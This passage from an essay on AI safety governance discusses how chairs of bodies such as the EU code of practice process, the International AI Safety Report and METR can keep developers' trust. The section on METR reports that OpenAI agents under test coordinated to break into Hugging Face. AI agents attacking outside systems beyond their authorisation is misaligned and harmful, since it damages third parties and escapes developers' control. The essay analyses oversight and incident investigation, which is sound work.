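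xAI's choice is also useful to a chair. Because the code had separate chapters, a company that disliked the rules on copyright could still accept those on safety. A single text would have forced xAI to take everything or nothing. The chair of a safety body could likewise separate incident reports from testing rules, although companies may then sign only the chapters that cost them least.

According to Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?*, the Commission invited companies that signed the code to join a task force on putting it into practice. This rewards signing with influence over later versions. It may also strengthen the campaigners' complaint about access, unless campaigners have a similar role in revising the code. The chairs had finished their main job when the code came out. They did not have to ask Meta for a confidential incident report the next month, so the European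 case does not show whether they could have kept its trust.

### A scientific chair with known opinions

The British government asked Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, to chair the International AI Safety Report after the AI summit at Bletchley Park in 2023. The report summarises the evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, the risks it poses and ways to reduce them. About 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD nominated experts to an advisory panel, and a separate group of researchers did much of the writing. Governments and companies could comment, but the independent experts kept control of the text.

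The first full edition, published in January 2025, mostly describes disagreements instead of settling them. For example, it gives the range of expert views on how soon a danger might arrive. It also makes no policy recommendations, so Bengio has less power over developers than the chair of a standards body would. Companies have less reason to fight over the report because nothing in it requires them to delay a model.

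Bengio still has considerable discretion over emphasis. Shortly before the first edition came out, OpenAI released striking test results for a new model called o3, too late for the experts to assess. Bengio added a note under his own name about what the results might mean. Using his own name was a good choice because readers could see that the judgement was his, and the other experts did not have to answer for it. The W3C chairs, by contrast, called their own ruling a group decision.

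Outside the report, Bengio is an advocate. He signed the 2023 open letter that asked developers to pause training their most powerful systems for six months, and in 2025 he founded LawZero, a nonprofit that works on safer AI. He is therefore not neutral about how worried people should be, and LawZero may find it easier to raise money when people are more worried. He could still be impartial between developers, since his warnings apply to all of them.

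His advocacy probably affects trust in some conclusions more than in others. When the report warns of a danger, a sceptical developer can say that the chair has believed in that danger for years. Myers's argument about advice that goes against an adviser's leaning gives the same developer good reason to believe the report when it finds the evidence for a danger weak. The results for committed supporters in Arad and Carnevale's experiment suggest that a developer with much to lose may reject an unwelcome conclusion whatever the chair's history.

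A co-chair who publicly doubts the larger risks would make alarming conclusions harder to dismiss. This would be even more useful in a body that issues findings about particular companies, because readers cannot check the evidence in published research as they can for most of Bengio's report. But if each chair could veto the other's sentences, the arrangement could produce bland compromises. Letting either chair publish a signed dissent would avoid that.

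### METR's investigation of OpenAI's agents

METR, the evaluation group that Barnes leads, has had a harder task than summarising published work. It investigated, as an outsider, the conduct of AI agents that broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, in July 2026. OpenAI was testing the agents at the time and, according to Nolan, later gave details of how they had coordinated.

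OpenAI could not easily have made its own account believable, because it had an interest in presenting the attack as an accident of one test and other developers could not check it. METR is funded by donations and has said it takes no payment from developers for its evaluations.

Even with funding from donations, METR depends on developers for access. If it publishes something harsh, a company can refuse access next time. METR also disclosed that OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve its 2025 report on GPT-5 because the report drew on sensitive information. Even if everything an outside evaluator publishes on such terms is honest, readers cannot tell what the company asked it to remove.

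A developer can also choose when to call in an outsider. Hugging Face had disclosed the attack before OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely source, so OpenAI could no longer keep the matter quiet. Suppose a developer has ten serious incidents and invites an investigator only into the three that outsiders already know about. Readers of the three reports would learn nothing about the other seven incidents, however good the reports were. A shared body could prevent this by requiring an investigation of certain incidents, whether or not the developer wants one.

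Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to embed outside evaluators with access similar to an employee's. Permanent access would make it harder for a developer to choose which incidents the evaluators see, and it would give a chair the independent information needed in Fey and Ramsay's model. But evaluators who spend years at one company may grow sympathetic to it or hope for a job there. Moving them between developers would help, as long as they kept each developer's secrets.

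METR reported on one company, and Google or Anthropic may have accepted its account easily because it concerned a competitor. The chair of a shared body would also need the trust of the company under investigation. She could give that company a fixed period to correct facts and remove trade secrets, but no power to change the conclusions, and state in the published report how much the company had removed. If OpenAI objected to a passage that stayed in, readers would at least know that the investigator had been free to keep it.
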